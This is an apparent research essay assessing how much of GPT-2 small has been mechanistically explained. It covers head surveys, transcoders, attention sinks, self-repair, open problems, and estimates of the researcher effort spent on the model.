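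Anyone can browse the GPT-2 small dictionaries on Neuronpedia. The dictionary for attention layer 2 has 24,576 entries, including number 14,031, which GPT-3.5 labelled "people's names". Each entry uses 768 numbers to read the activations and another 768 to rebuild them, so the dictionary has about 38 million parameters. That is 16 times as many as the 2.4 million in the attention layer itself, yet the dictionary leaves 10% of the damage from ablating the layer unrepaired.

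### A role for every head

Kissane and colleagues also used their dictionaries to survey all 144 attention heads. Because the input was the output of 12 heads laid end to end, each entry's direction divides into 12 slices of 64 numbers. The share of entry i that belongs to head k is

h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

where d(i, k) is the slice for that head, the double bars mean its length, and the sum runs over all 12 heads in the layer. For each head, the researchers took the ten entries with the highest shares, looked at the text on which those entries were active, and wrote a brief description of what they had in common.

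In layers 0 to 3, most heads dealt with single words, word pairs and other syntax. From layer 4 to layer 9, the groups became more abstract. The leading entries for head 7.9, for example, mostly concerned reasoning and justification, with words such as "believe" and "clearly". In the last layers, the entries were simpler again, and many concerned grammar or completing common phrases.

The survey supports some of the earlier work on individual behaviours. The person describing the heads mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had already studied, but still identified known induction, previous token, successor and duplicate token heads. All ten leading entries for head 6.9 concerned induction. But some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit showed no sign of the roles they play there, perhaps because choosing between names is a small part of what they do.

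Only 14 heads had top ten entries that all seemed related, so the researchers estimate that at least 90% of the heads perform several unrelated tasks. Head 10.2, for instance, appeared both to copy numbers and to complete web addresses. When the researchers ablated each head in layer 10 in turn, removing 10.2 clearly increased the loss on both tasks.

The survey also suggested a testable answer to the old question of why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads. Head 5.5 responds to an earlier occurrence of the current token, while head 5.1 responds mostly when the last several tokens match. To test this, the researchers altered passages with long matches so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token it would normally copy fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05.

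If every labelled head counts as explained, the survey raises the share of GPT-2 small's heads that are explained from the 22% in the best-known circuits to 100%. But nobody has tested most of these labels as thoroughly as McDougall and colleagues tested theirs for head 10.7. The survey considered only ten entries per head and favoured those that came mainly from one head, so it could easily miss a head's less prominent functions and anything that several heads do together.

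### Transcoders and replacement models

A dictionary of a layer's output doesn't explain how the layer produced it. In an MLP, one entry usually combines many neurons, so tracing how an earlier feature leads to a later one still means going through all those neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), it is a much wider MLP that receives the same input as the original and learns to produce the same output, with a penalty on activity that keeps most of its units off. In effect, the loss becomes

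L = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where T(x) is the transcoder's output and f the activity of its units.

Each unit then reads one direction and writes another. If an earlier unit writes d and a later unit reads e, the direct connection between them is the dot product d · e, which is the same for every text, apart from the model's rescaling steps. Dunefsky and Chlenski released transcoders for GPT-2 small in *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models*, and readers can explore them on Neuronpedia.

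The work on interference weights showed that a large fixed connection may serve no purpose. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that researchers at Anthropic had already noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, went unused across millions of tokens because the two features each one linked were never active together. Even a perfect list of features would not solve this problem.

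With a transcoder for every MLP, researchers can build what Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model, in which readable parts replace the originals. The interpretability company Goodfire built one for GPT-2 small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, using cross-layer transcoders trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The units of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers instead of just one. These transcoders replace the MLPs and leave the attention heads unchanged.

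nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, set out to replace the attention heads too, at every layer of GPT-2. The method uses three kinds of transcoder:

- A query-key transcoder reproduces where each head attends. It consists of two separate networks, one for the queries and one for the keys.
- A value transcoder reproduces the information that the heads move.
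- An MLP transcoder reproduces the output of the neurons.

The query and key networks each have about 10 to 20 active features per token, with fewer in the early layers and more in the later ones. All the heads in a layer share these features, but each head has its own vector for each feature. To find how strongly a head at position t attends to position s, the method adds up the vectors of the active query features at t and the active key features at s, giving q̂ and k̂, and calculates

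score = q̂ · k̂ / 8

where 8 is the usual √64. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of active features, plus some constant parts. Each term has a readable form, such as "a verb here looks for a name there".

With 10 to 20 active features on each side, a single attention score has 100 to 400 terms, one for each pair of features. The Mary-and-John sentence has 14 tokens, which gives 105 pairs of positions for each of the 144 heads, or 15,120 scores. That makes between 1.5 and 6 million pairs of features for one short sentence, before counting the MLPs. Most of them may be negligible, but someone still has to find the ones that matter. nuppal therefore aims to pick out the features behind a chosen behaviour rather than label them all.

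Even if a query-key transcoder is trained to match attention patterns, the whole replacement may still predict text poorly. The decisive test of complete reverse engineering would be to replace every component at once, without corrections, and measure the loss. A low loss would show only that the features carry enough information, and a person would still have to work out what they mean.

### How the errors build up

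All the scores for the attention dictionaries come from replacing one layer at a time. Replacing a layer did between 1% (layer 0) and 24% (layer 8) as much damage as ablating it. These percentages can't be added or multiplied to give a figure for the whole model, because ablating some layers does more damage than ablating others.

Replacing several layers together creates a further problem. Let F be what a real layer adds to the residual stream, and G what its replacement adds. If the earlier replacements have already shifted the stream from x to x + δ, then after this layer the error is

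δ + [F(x + δ) − F(x)] + [G(x + δ) − F(x + δ)]

Here δ is the error already in the stream, and F(x + δ) − F(x) is how much that error would change the real layer's output. G(x + δ) − F(x + δ) is the replacement's own error. When researchers replace only one layer, δ is zero, so they measure only the replacement's own error, on the kind of input it was trained on. In a full replacement, every layer after the first receives altered input.

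The combined error can vary widely. Suppose that each of the 24 replacements, one per attention or MLP layer, introduces an error of the same size, and that later layers neither amplify nor correct it. The total is about five times a single error if the errors point in unrelated directions, but 24 times if they all point the same way. Real layers may amplify the errors or partly correct them through self-repair. Paulo and Belrose's result for Pythia 160M suggests that there is little room for the errors to grow, since replacing just one MLP reduced the model's performance to that of one trained on a quarter of the data.

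Researchers often avoid the problem by adding the reconstruction errors back. Goodfire distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses only the transcoders' output, from a local one, which adds back each transcoder's error on the text being studied. This correction restores the original MLP outputs, so the local model predicts the next token exactly as GPT-2 small does, however poor the transcoders are. The local model is useful for tracing one prediction, but its accuracy is not evidence that the features are complete.

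*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* makes the same correction explicit. It uses dictionaries for the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, which together with the position embeddings account for everything in GPT-2's residual stream:

x = p + Σ (labelled features + ε)

where p is the position embedding and ε is the error of each dictionary. With 12 layers, there are 25 dictionaries and so 25 error terms at the end of the model. The equation is exact because the errors contain whatever the features miss.

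Interpretability researchers sometimes call this remainder "dark matter", because it affects the model's behaviour but doesn't appear in the inventory. It is unlikely to be pure noise. The sparsity penalty drops faint features and weakens strong ones, as the calculation with λ showed, and a dictionary of limited size leaves out very rare features. Some of the network's computation may also not consist of a few active directions, in which case a larger dictionary would not capture it neatly. If the remainder has such structure, treating it as random error would hide part of the model's computation.

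### Readable features in random networks

The 80% figure for the attention dictionaries needs a comparison, because a readable feature may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

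A language model wrote a description of 100 randomly chosen entries from each dictionary, then judged whether the tokens marked in various passages matched the description. In many settings, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that even the same word had a different input every time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

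The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. If the word "dog" always enters as the same vector, it will leave a recognisable trace in later layers, whatever the weights are. A dictionary can contain an entry for that trace, and "the word dog" would be an accurate label for it. But the label describes the text and doesn't explain how a trained network would use the word.

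Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in the kind of features they contain. They measured how widely each entry's activity spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models, where entries mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The smallest random models also scored noticeably worse than the trained ones. GPT-2 small is near the small end of the range, so the result may apply to it less strongly.

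In GPT-2 small's attention layers, the entries that are easiest to read may be the weakest evidence of what the model learned in training. The researchers judged 97% of layer 0's sampled entries interpretable, one of the best scores in the survey, but features for single words and pairs of words dominate the early layers, and a random network might well have many of those. The entries for reasoning and justification in layer 7 are better evidence of learning, though the researchers could interpret only 70% of that layer's sample. Running the same inspection on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would show how much of the 80% average depends on training.

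## What remains unexplained in GPT-2 small

Labels for every attention head and thousands of features still don't explain how GPT-2 small turns its input into a prediction. The gaps in our understanding begin in the first of its 12 layers.

### Layer 0 by hand

One person set out to reverse engineer GPT-2 small alone, deliberately ignoring earlier research and working almost entirely from the weights, without looking at which texts activated each part. The work started at the input, with layer 0. This was a natural place to start because tokens can't affect one another before the first attention heads, so everything up to that point depends only on a token and its position.

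GPT-2 small's position table has 768 columns, but only about 60 of them carry position information that affects the loss. Some of these rise or fall steadily through the text, while others follow a wave that repeats after half the context length. About 670 columns mainly carry information about the token, and the two groups hardly overlap. Deleting the token information from the 30 most positional columns lowered the loss. Training could not have produced this improvement, because the model uses the same token table for input and output, and the deletion changed only the input.

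The author then split each attention score into its sources. Queries and keys each contain contributions from the token, the position and two biases, which makes 16 products. Eight of these add the same amount to the score at every earlier position. Softmax cancels such constants, so only the other eight affect attention.

Most heads in layer 0 favour recent positions. Heads 3, 4, 6 and 7 attend to the rest of an unfinished word, and heads 1, 5 and 10 attend to earlier copies of the same token. Heads 0, 2 and 8 attend to words that clarify the context. For example, "Aber" appears almost only in "Abercrombie" and "Aberforth", and head 2 attends to words that would distinguish the clothing shop from the Harry Potter character. Wang and colleagues had separately classed heads 0.1 and 0.10 as duplicate token heads, which is good evidence that the method works.

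The author could only guess what head 9 was for and found little structure in head 11. The calculation also simplified the rescaling step before the heads, and in one example the scores came out consistently 0.5 to 1 too low. A constant error has little effect on attention, but it matters in the MLP, whose neurons respond to the size of their input. The write-up stops just before the MLP. To finish layer 0, someone would have to replace the whole layer with written rules and show that the loss barely rises.

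### The MLPs and stored facts

The first MLP is probably the best understood of the 12. Removing it ruins GPT-2 small's predictions. A plausible explanation is that the model uses the same token table for input and output, which makes the table a compromise between the two, and the first MLP converts each token into a form that later layers can use. McDougall and colleagues relied on this idea when they passed every token through the first MLP before calculating how head 10.7 would treat it.

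The other 11 MLPs contain about 52 million parameters, or 42% of the model. Researchers have explained only fragments of them, such as the ten neurons that roughly compute "greater than" and the pair that adjusts the model's certainty. MLPs are hard to explain even in networks that don't process language. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe trying to explain networks that recognise handwritten digits. A network with no hidden layer was fairly easy because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with one hidden layer, the neurons looked inscrutable. In early 2024 the researchers saw this as part of a wider lack of success with MLPs in small but real networks.

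Nobody has a full account of how GPT-2 small stores facts and looks them up. The token embeddings contain some facts. In the layer-0 project, shifting the vector for "Merkel" from Germany towards another country brought one of that country's politicians into the five nearest tokens. But many names span several tokens, so the model has to combine the tokens, retrieve the fact and move it to the end of the sentence. Researchers have yet to trace all these steps through the weights.

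It can also be hard to tell whether the model is recalling a fact. GPT-2 gives French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but it may only associate French-sounding names with French. A convincing explanation would predict from the weights which facts GPT-2 small gets right and which names lead it to wrong answers.

### What the heads do, and why they attend where they do

Most labels for heads come from selected examples, so two labels may describe the same behaviour. On repeated random text, some heads lower the score of the token that would continue the repetition, the reverse of induction. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that did this strongly also tended to suppress the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences, and concluded that both behaviours were copy suppression.

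The name "backup name mover" is also misleading. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that these heads sometimes move names in ordinary text even when nobody has removed any part of the model. Closing this gap would take a single description of each head and a measurement of how much of the head's effect on ordinary text that description covers. Of the model's 144 heads, only head 10.7 has both.

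Even for head 10.7, researchers don't fully understand why it attends where it does. McDougall and colleagues tested the two halves of their account separately. Restricting the head's attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly preserved 95.2% of its effect. Keeping only the part of its output that suppressed those tokens preserved 81.1%. They could therefore predict fairly well where the head would attend. But when they reduced its input to the directions that stand for predicted tokens, performance dropped sharply, so the head must also be using other information that accompanies the predictions. The team names this as the main limitation of its work in *All's Fair in Love and Love*.

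Another open question is how duplicate token heads find earlier copies of the current token, even though the best match for any token is the token itself. Wang and colleagues ran out of time to study how the weights do this. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a GPT-2 head in which "red" attends to "blue" and "green" but never to "red". If there are no other colours, it attends to the start of the text. This rule predicts the attention pattern, but a full explanation would also show how the weights exclude identical words while including similar ones.

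Features may help here. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a two-week project, found readable features in the queries and keys of some GPT-2 small heads, and nuppal's transcoders extend the idea to every layer. The decisive result would be to predict a head's attention on new text from a list of named features, leaving little of it unexplained.

### The first token and the very large activations

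Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. From the fourth layer to the eleventh, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56% of their attention on average, compared with about 3% if attention were spread evenly.

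Part of the reason is the query bias, a fixed list of 64 numbers that each head adds to every query. It contributes the following term to the attention score of position j:

Δⱼ = b · (W xⱼ)

Here b is the query bias, xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W is the weight matrix that turns xⱼ into a key. The term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so a position with a large Δ draws attention from every token that can attend to it. Δ is much larger at the first position than at any other.

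The large value comes from the position table. The first MLP turns the embedding of position one into a vector with three entries more than 15 standard deviations from the average, at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of the residual stream. In most layers, the query biases and key weights are especially sensitive to these three coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one part at a time.

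| Change to the model | First-token attention that remains |
|---|---|
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 99.7% |
| Give position one the embedding of position two | 3.0% |
| Swap the first MLP's position signals for positions one and two | 6.2% |
| Remove all query biases | 44.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100% |

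The attention sink depends on position, not on the word. But without the query biases, the first token still receives 25% of the attention, about seven times an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave the cause of the remaining sink to future work.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that the large values first appear in GPT-2 immediately after the GELU step in the first MLP. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites values of up to 3,000 in the second-to-last layer. But the explanation may not cover every unusually large value. In GPT-2 medium, some coordinates are large at all positions, and *From Attention to Activation* (2024) argues that these are unrelated to the sink.

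The purpose of the sink is less clear. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that it prevents over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends information from different positions too much. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually small value vectors, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. This would make the first token a useful place for a head to put attention it doesn't need.

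*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also suggests that the large activations have a function. Its models had a separate, protected channel for their answers, which might have made the large activations unnecessary, but training recreated them inside that channel. To settle the question for GPT-2 small, researchers would have to remove the sink without disturbing anything else, then see which predictions got worse.

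### Odd tokens and rare features

Experiments on samples of text can miss anything rare. Rushing and Nanda used a million tokens for GPT-2 small. If a feature is active on average once in 10 million tokens, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing it. A description based on the sample could look complete while leaving the feature out.

The vocabulary also contains "glitch tokens", which rarely occur in ordinary text. They stood out in the layer-0 project because their embeddings were nearly identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was between 0.85 and 1, compared with 0.65 for "big" and "large". No well-known circuit covers them.

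Analyzing the weights directly avoids sampling, at least when the inputs are short. The layer-0 project could compare all 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. But there are about 127 trillion sequences of three tokens, so ruling out unexpected behavior on longer text would take an argument that doesn't depend on checking every case.

### Heads that oppose the answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary" after other heads have raised it. This kind of suppression is often useful. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", head 10.7 suppresses a second "Adobe", which makes the right word, "passwords", more likely.

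Wang and colleagues suggested that heads that suppress copying let the model hedge, since a confident mistake greatly increases the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that one such head, 10.7, reduces the loss overall, but they don't know why training produces heads like this when it could presumably have produced heads that copy the right amount. Following the copying and suppressing heads through training might show which developed first and whether suppression arose in response to excessive copying.

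### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that the eight backup heads, which mostly take over when the three main name movers are removed, behaved in different ways. Four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and the last seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

McDougall and colleagues found that the opposing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also contribute to this self-repair. They have less to suppress when the name movers don't promote "Mary", which accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the names task. Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

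Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could lead it to develop backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer on factual prompts, and how far the score fell when they removed the layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and late MLPs that had been lowering the score lowered it less.

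Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, in models including GPT-2 small. They defined

self-repair = Δscore − Δdirect

where Δscore is the change in the right token's score after they replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and Δdirect is the change in what the head itself contributes. If a head was adding 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

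Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from the final rescaling of the stream rather than from any head or neuron. Removing a head often makes the stream slightly smaller, so the rescaling leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a score of 15, and removing it shrinks the stream by 2%. The score drops to 14.5, but the rescaling raises it to about 14.8, so the net fall is only about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

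Neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output provide more of the repair, since they have less to cancel when the head is removed. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they are not always the same ones. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten main contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

It is still unclear why self-repair exists. Perhaps each layer refines the model's prediction, and later heads make whatever corrections are still needed. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, which counts against this as a general explanation. Some self-repair may also be an accident that occurs when removing a head puts the model into a state that no real text would produce. A good theory would predict how much repair follows when a given head is removed on a given sentence.

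### Why finished pieces don't add up

Because of self-repair, researchers can't measure the effect of removing each part separately and add up the results. If either of two heads can perform a task alone, the model fails at the task only when researchers remove both, so anyone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few heads usually matter so much that their effects are still visible after partial repair. Borderline heads may still be wrongly included or left out. An account of the whole model would also need the size of each effect, not just a list of important parts.

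Some attention heads take part in more than one task, which makes them harder to explain. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 normally continue repeated text, but in the Mary-and-John circuit their output points to the position of the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. In 2024, a contributor to a public tracker of open problems reported that several sequence tasks share head 9.1, but called the work rushed. Separate accounts of these tasks don't explain what a shared head does when two of the tasks arise in the same sentence.

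Attention heads may not be the right units for explaining GPT-2 small. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, and that some representations may span several layers. Features avoid some of these problems, but they reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, and some of the connections between them may be interference weights that serve no purpose.

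Each explanation also depends on parts that nobody has explained. The circuit for names needs working MLPs, and the account of head 10.7 starts from predictions made by earlier layers. Combining these explanations would require explaining those parts too.

### One sentence, step by step

The task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" shows how fully GPT-2 small's behaviour can be explained in a favourable case.

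| Step | Explained? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the text into tokens and add positions | Yes | The meaning of many directions in the embeddings |
| Gather nearby context in layer 0 | Partly | A test of how much the head labels cover |
| Detect that "John" is repeated | Mostly | How the weights find a copy but ignore the token itself |
| Carry this information to "to" | Partly | Why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" |
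| Copy "Mary" to the output | Mostly | When the backup heads take over, and by how much |
| Lower the score of "Mary" | Mostly | What else head 10.7 reads from the stream |
| Process the sentence in the later MLPs | No | Almost everything |
| Determine that a name should come next | No | The parts responsible |
| Set the probability of "Mary" | No | The scores of all the other tokens |

The last row covers a large part of the prediction. Across sentences of this kind, the right name scores 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as likely. Its average probability is 49%, so the wrong name gets only one or two per cent. The circuit helps to explain the choice between the two names, but not how the model divides the remaining half of the probability among some 50,000 other tokens, and for most sentences nobody has traced even the part of the computation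 that this circuit covers.

### Which old problems have researchers solved?

In late 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, many of them about GPT-2 small. Contributors rarely updated the public tracker, so it is a poor guide to later progress. For example, it has no entry for work on three-letter acronyms, although *MechRL* (2026) cites a published circuit for them.

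| Problem on the list | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does dropout cause backup behaviour? | It isn't necessary, since models without dropout also show self-repair |
| What do the negative heads do outside the names task? | Largely answered for head 10.7 |
| How does the model predict three-letter acronyms? | Published circuit |
| How does it choose pronouns? | Preliminary circuit |
| Why are some coordinates so large? | Origin known for three, purpose disputed |
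| Why are there so many induction heads? | Partly answered, since some need longer matches than others |
| Why is removing the first MLP so damaging? | Plausible explanation |
| What do the later MLPs do in the names task? | Open |
| How does the model recall facts? | Open for the full process |

Researchers have made the most progress on attention heads and single behaviours. The open problems mostly involve MLPs, where the layer-0 project also stopped.

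AI systems now do some of the work of finding circuits. *MechRL* used reinforcement learning to train a single program that cuts GPT-2 small down to circuits for twelve behaviours. This could save people a lot of searching, but they would still have to explain what the parts of each circuit compute.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also uses agents to produce explanations. Some of its tests use models with known algorithms, so the researchers can check the answers without relying on published explanations that an agent might remember. This check isn't possible for GPT-2 small, because its algorithms are not known in advance. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to match human explanations, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one task and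 could guess others from superficial cues.

There is no clear case yet of an AI agent solving one of the open problems in GPT-2 small. The open problems about MLPs would be a better test of agents than the Mary-and-John circuit, because their solutions haven't been published and an agent couldn't simply recall them.

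## How much effort was spent, and on what

The long list of unexplained parts is evidence that GPT-2 small is hard to explain only if researchers have tried hard to explain them. The yardstick argument's first premise is that they have tried hard. Many papers use the model, but researchers often chose it to try out a method, and such a project can succeed without explaining anything new about the model.

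### The main results since 2021

Mechanistic interpretability began with networks other than GPT-2 small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says Chris Olah was one of the first people to try to systematically understand all the parts of a neural network. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the standard network to study in the early field was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

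Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models in 2021, comparing the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They cited unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in GPT-3 and similar systems as their motivation, in a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). So from the start, the models people most wanted to explain were much larger than GPT-2 small.

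| Date | Result | Networks studied |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Framework for reading attention heads | Toy models |
| 2022 | Evidence that induction heads help models learn from context | Models of many sizes |
| 2022 | Circuit for choosing the right name | GPT-2 small |
| Late 2022 | Nanda's list of 200 open problems | Several, often GPT-2 small |
| 2023 | Algorithm for modular addition | Toy model |
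| 2023 | Circuit for later years, account of head 10.7 | GPT-2 small |
| 2023 | Automated circuit search | GPT-2 small and others |
| 2023 | Machine-written descriptions of every neuron | GPT-2 XL |
| 2024 | Labels for all 144 heads, study of universal neurons | GPT-2 small and others |
| 2024 | Dictionary of 16 million features | GPT-4 |
| 2025 | Circuits of features in a commercial model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
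| November 2025 | Readable circuits in models trained to be sparse | New small models |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's team announces its change of course | None |
| January 2026 | *AlgZoo* | Networks with up to 1,408 parameters |
| 2026 | Partial explanation of the attention sink | GPT-2 small |
| November 2026 | Transcoders for every layer | GPT-2 |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's team announces its change of course | None |

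Work on GPT-2 small never stopped, but it was done in separate projects, and most teams moved on after one or two. From 2024, many researchers turned to much larger models and others went back to much smaller ones. There is no published account of a team working for several years on the whole of GPT-2 small.

### Testing methods and explaining the model

GPT-2 small is useful for testing methods because their results can be compared with circuits already found by hand. Researchers tested the automated circuit searches this way. Miller and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues, used the circuit for names to examine how researchers score circuits. This work changed how much confidence the circuit deserves, but it wasn't meant to explain another part of the model.

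Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) offers a reason for this pattern. When researchers study a model very different from future systems, most of what they learn about it has no direct use for safety, and the main value is finding out which methods work. For that purpose, a good explanation of one attention head in GPT-2 small may be enough, and explaining the other 143 would add little.

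About a dozen projects mainly tried to explain something in the model itself. Four traced the circuits that predict names, later years, acronyms and pronouns. Others studied a head that never attends to its own token, copy suppression in head 10.7, universal neurons, context-dependent neurons, self-repair and the attention sink. The survey of all 144 heads and the layer-0 project had a wider scope. Only the layer-0 project set out to reverse engineer the entire model by hand, and its write-up stops before the first MLP.

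The division between developing methods and studying the model is rough, because many projects did both. Wang and colleagues invented path patching to find their circuit, and Kissane and colleagues surveyed the heads partly to show that their dictionaries were useful.

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest to classify. Google DeepMind's team does not count them as reverse engineering, because their errors are too large and they describe what a network represents rather than the mechanisms that compute it. On that view, a large part of the field's work since 2023 was not an attempt at complete reverse engineering.

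Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, adds that the field began by studying neurons and circuits directly, then fell back on extracting features with a second network because the neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. Cammarata now believes researchers misread the evidence of tangling. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise think that the supposed complexity of neurons led much of the field to concentrate on learned features. If they are right, some of the effort went into a problem that was smaller than it looked.

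A defender of the yardstick argument can fairly object to leaving out work on methods. Researchers built dictionaries and transcoders because they could not read the MLPs without them, so the years spent on these tools should count as work on understanding the MLPs, even when no one was looking at GPT-2 small. The objection is a good one for tools designed to explain whole models, but weaker for the many comparisons of circuit-finding algorithms on the names task, which mostly dealt with attention heads that people had already studied.

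### An estimate in person-years

The best available headcount for this kind of work comes from the *Reverse engineering* entry in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which gives 100 to 200 full-time researchers across all models. The figure is rough because Arb Research used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the subjects.

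The category is also broad, with 30 listed outputs that include work on adversarial examples and on AI agents that audit other models. None of the 30 has GPT-2 in its title, though some may have used the model. A neighbouring category, Shallow Review's *Other interpretability*, has another 30 to 60 researchers. Including them would raise both ends of the range by 30%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

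There is no comparable headcount for 2021 to 2024, so any total depends on a guess about growth. For a low figure, suppose that there were 100 researchers in 2025, that the number had doubled every year until then, and that it stayed the same in 2026. The total in person-years is

6 + 12.5 + 25 + 50 + 100 + 100 ≈ 290

A high estimate is 1,200 researcher-years, which assumes 200 researchers in each of the six years. Two hundred is certainly too many for the early years, when the field was much smaller.

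The share of this work that used GPT-2 small is unknown. A range of 5% to 25% seems wide enough to cover the early years, when the model was a standard choice, and 2025, when it was less prominent. That range implies 15 to 300 person-years, including all the tests of methods.

For the work meant to explain the model, the dozen projects are a better starting point. Some had a single author and others had about five. The total is 3 person-years if each project took one person three months, and 60 if each took five people a full year. Unpublished and less well-known projects must also exist, so the upper bound should allow for two more of the same size for every one on the list, which raises it to 180 person-years. A middle guess of three people for six months per project, with one missing project for every known one, gives 36 person-years.

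The narrowest category is work that covered a whole layer or every component of one type, with some prospect of extending to the entire model. Four projects might qualify: the survey of heads, the layer-0 project, the transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski released for GPT-2 small, and nuppal's replacement of every layer of GPT-2. Including the last is generous, since nuppal wants to find the features behind chosen behaviours. If each project took between one month and two years of one person's time, the total is between about four months and eight years.

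| Work, 2021 to 2026 | Lower bound (person-years) | Upper bound (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of any network | 290 | 1,200 |
| Any use of GPT-2 small | 15 | 300 |
| Explaining some part of GPT-2 small | 3 | 180 |
| Explaining GPT-2 small as a whole | 0.3 | 8 |

These bounds depend on the assumptions and are not confidence intervals. They also leave out work by AI agents, which matters more for 2026 than for earlier years. But even the upper bound for the last row is small for such a large task. If each attention head needed a person-year, the heads would take 144 person-years, not counting the MLPs.

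Researchers have studied GPT-2 small more than almost any other language model, and they have spent hundreds of person-years interpreting neural networks in general. But they have not made a large, sustained attempt to explain all of GPT-2 small.

### Underinvestment or poor returns

In *AlgZoo*, ARC argues that researchers who want full understanding have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partially understanding extremely complex ones. It acknowledges earlier work on small tasks such as modular addition and checking whether brackets balance, but does not think the field is close to fully understanding ARC's own tiny networks.

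Arb Research estimates that only 1 to 10 full-time researchers work on the approach ARC follows, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse engineering in general, which is consistent with the criticism. GPT-2 small is poorly suited to both kinds of work that ARC compares. It is far too complex for ARC's standard of full understanding, and too weak to show most of the behaviour that makes large models worth studying.

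One likely cause, according to ARC, is confusion over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean. A researcher who cannot tell when a small network is finished has little reason to keep working on it. Leo Gao describes a related incentive problem in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A stricter test makes results look worse, so a paper that meets a higher standard may seem no more impressive than an older one that met a lower standard. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. A commenter on the post wanted to go further and set up a laboratory to fully explain one-layer models, then two-layer and four-layer ones.

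If these explanations are right, more progress was possible and researchers had poor reasons for not pursuing it. But ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and still explained it only partly, which is a reason not to expect too much from effort alone.

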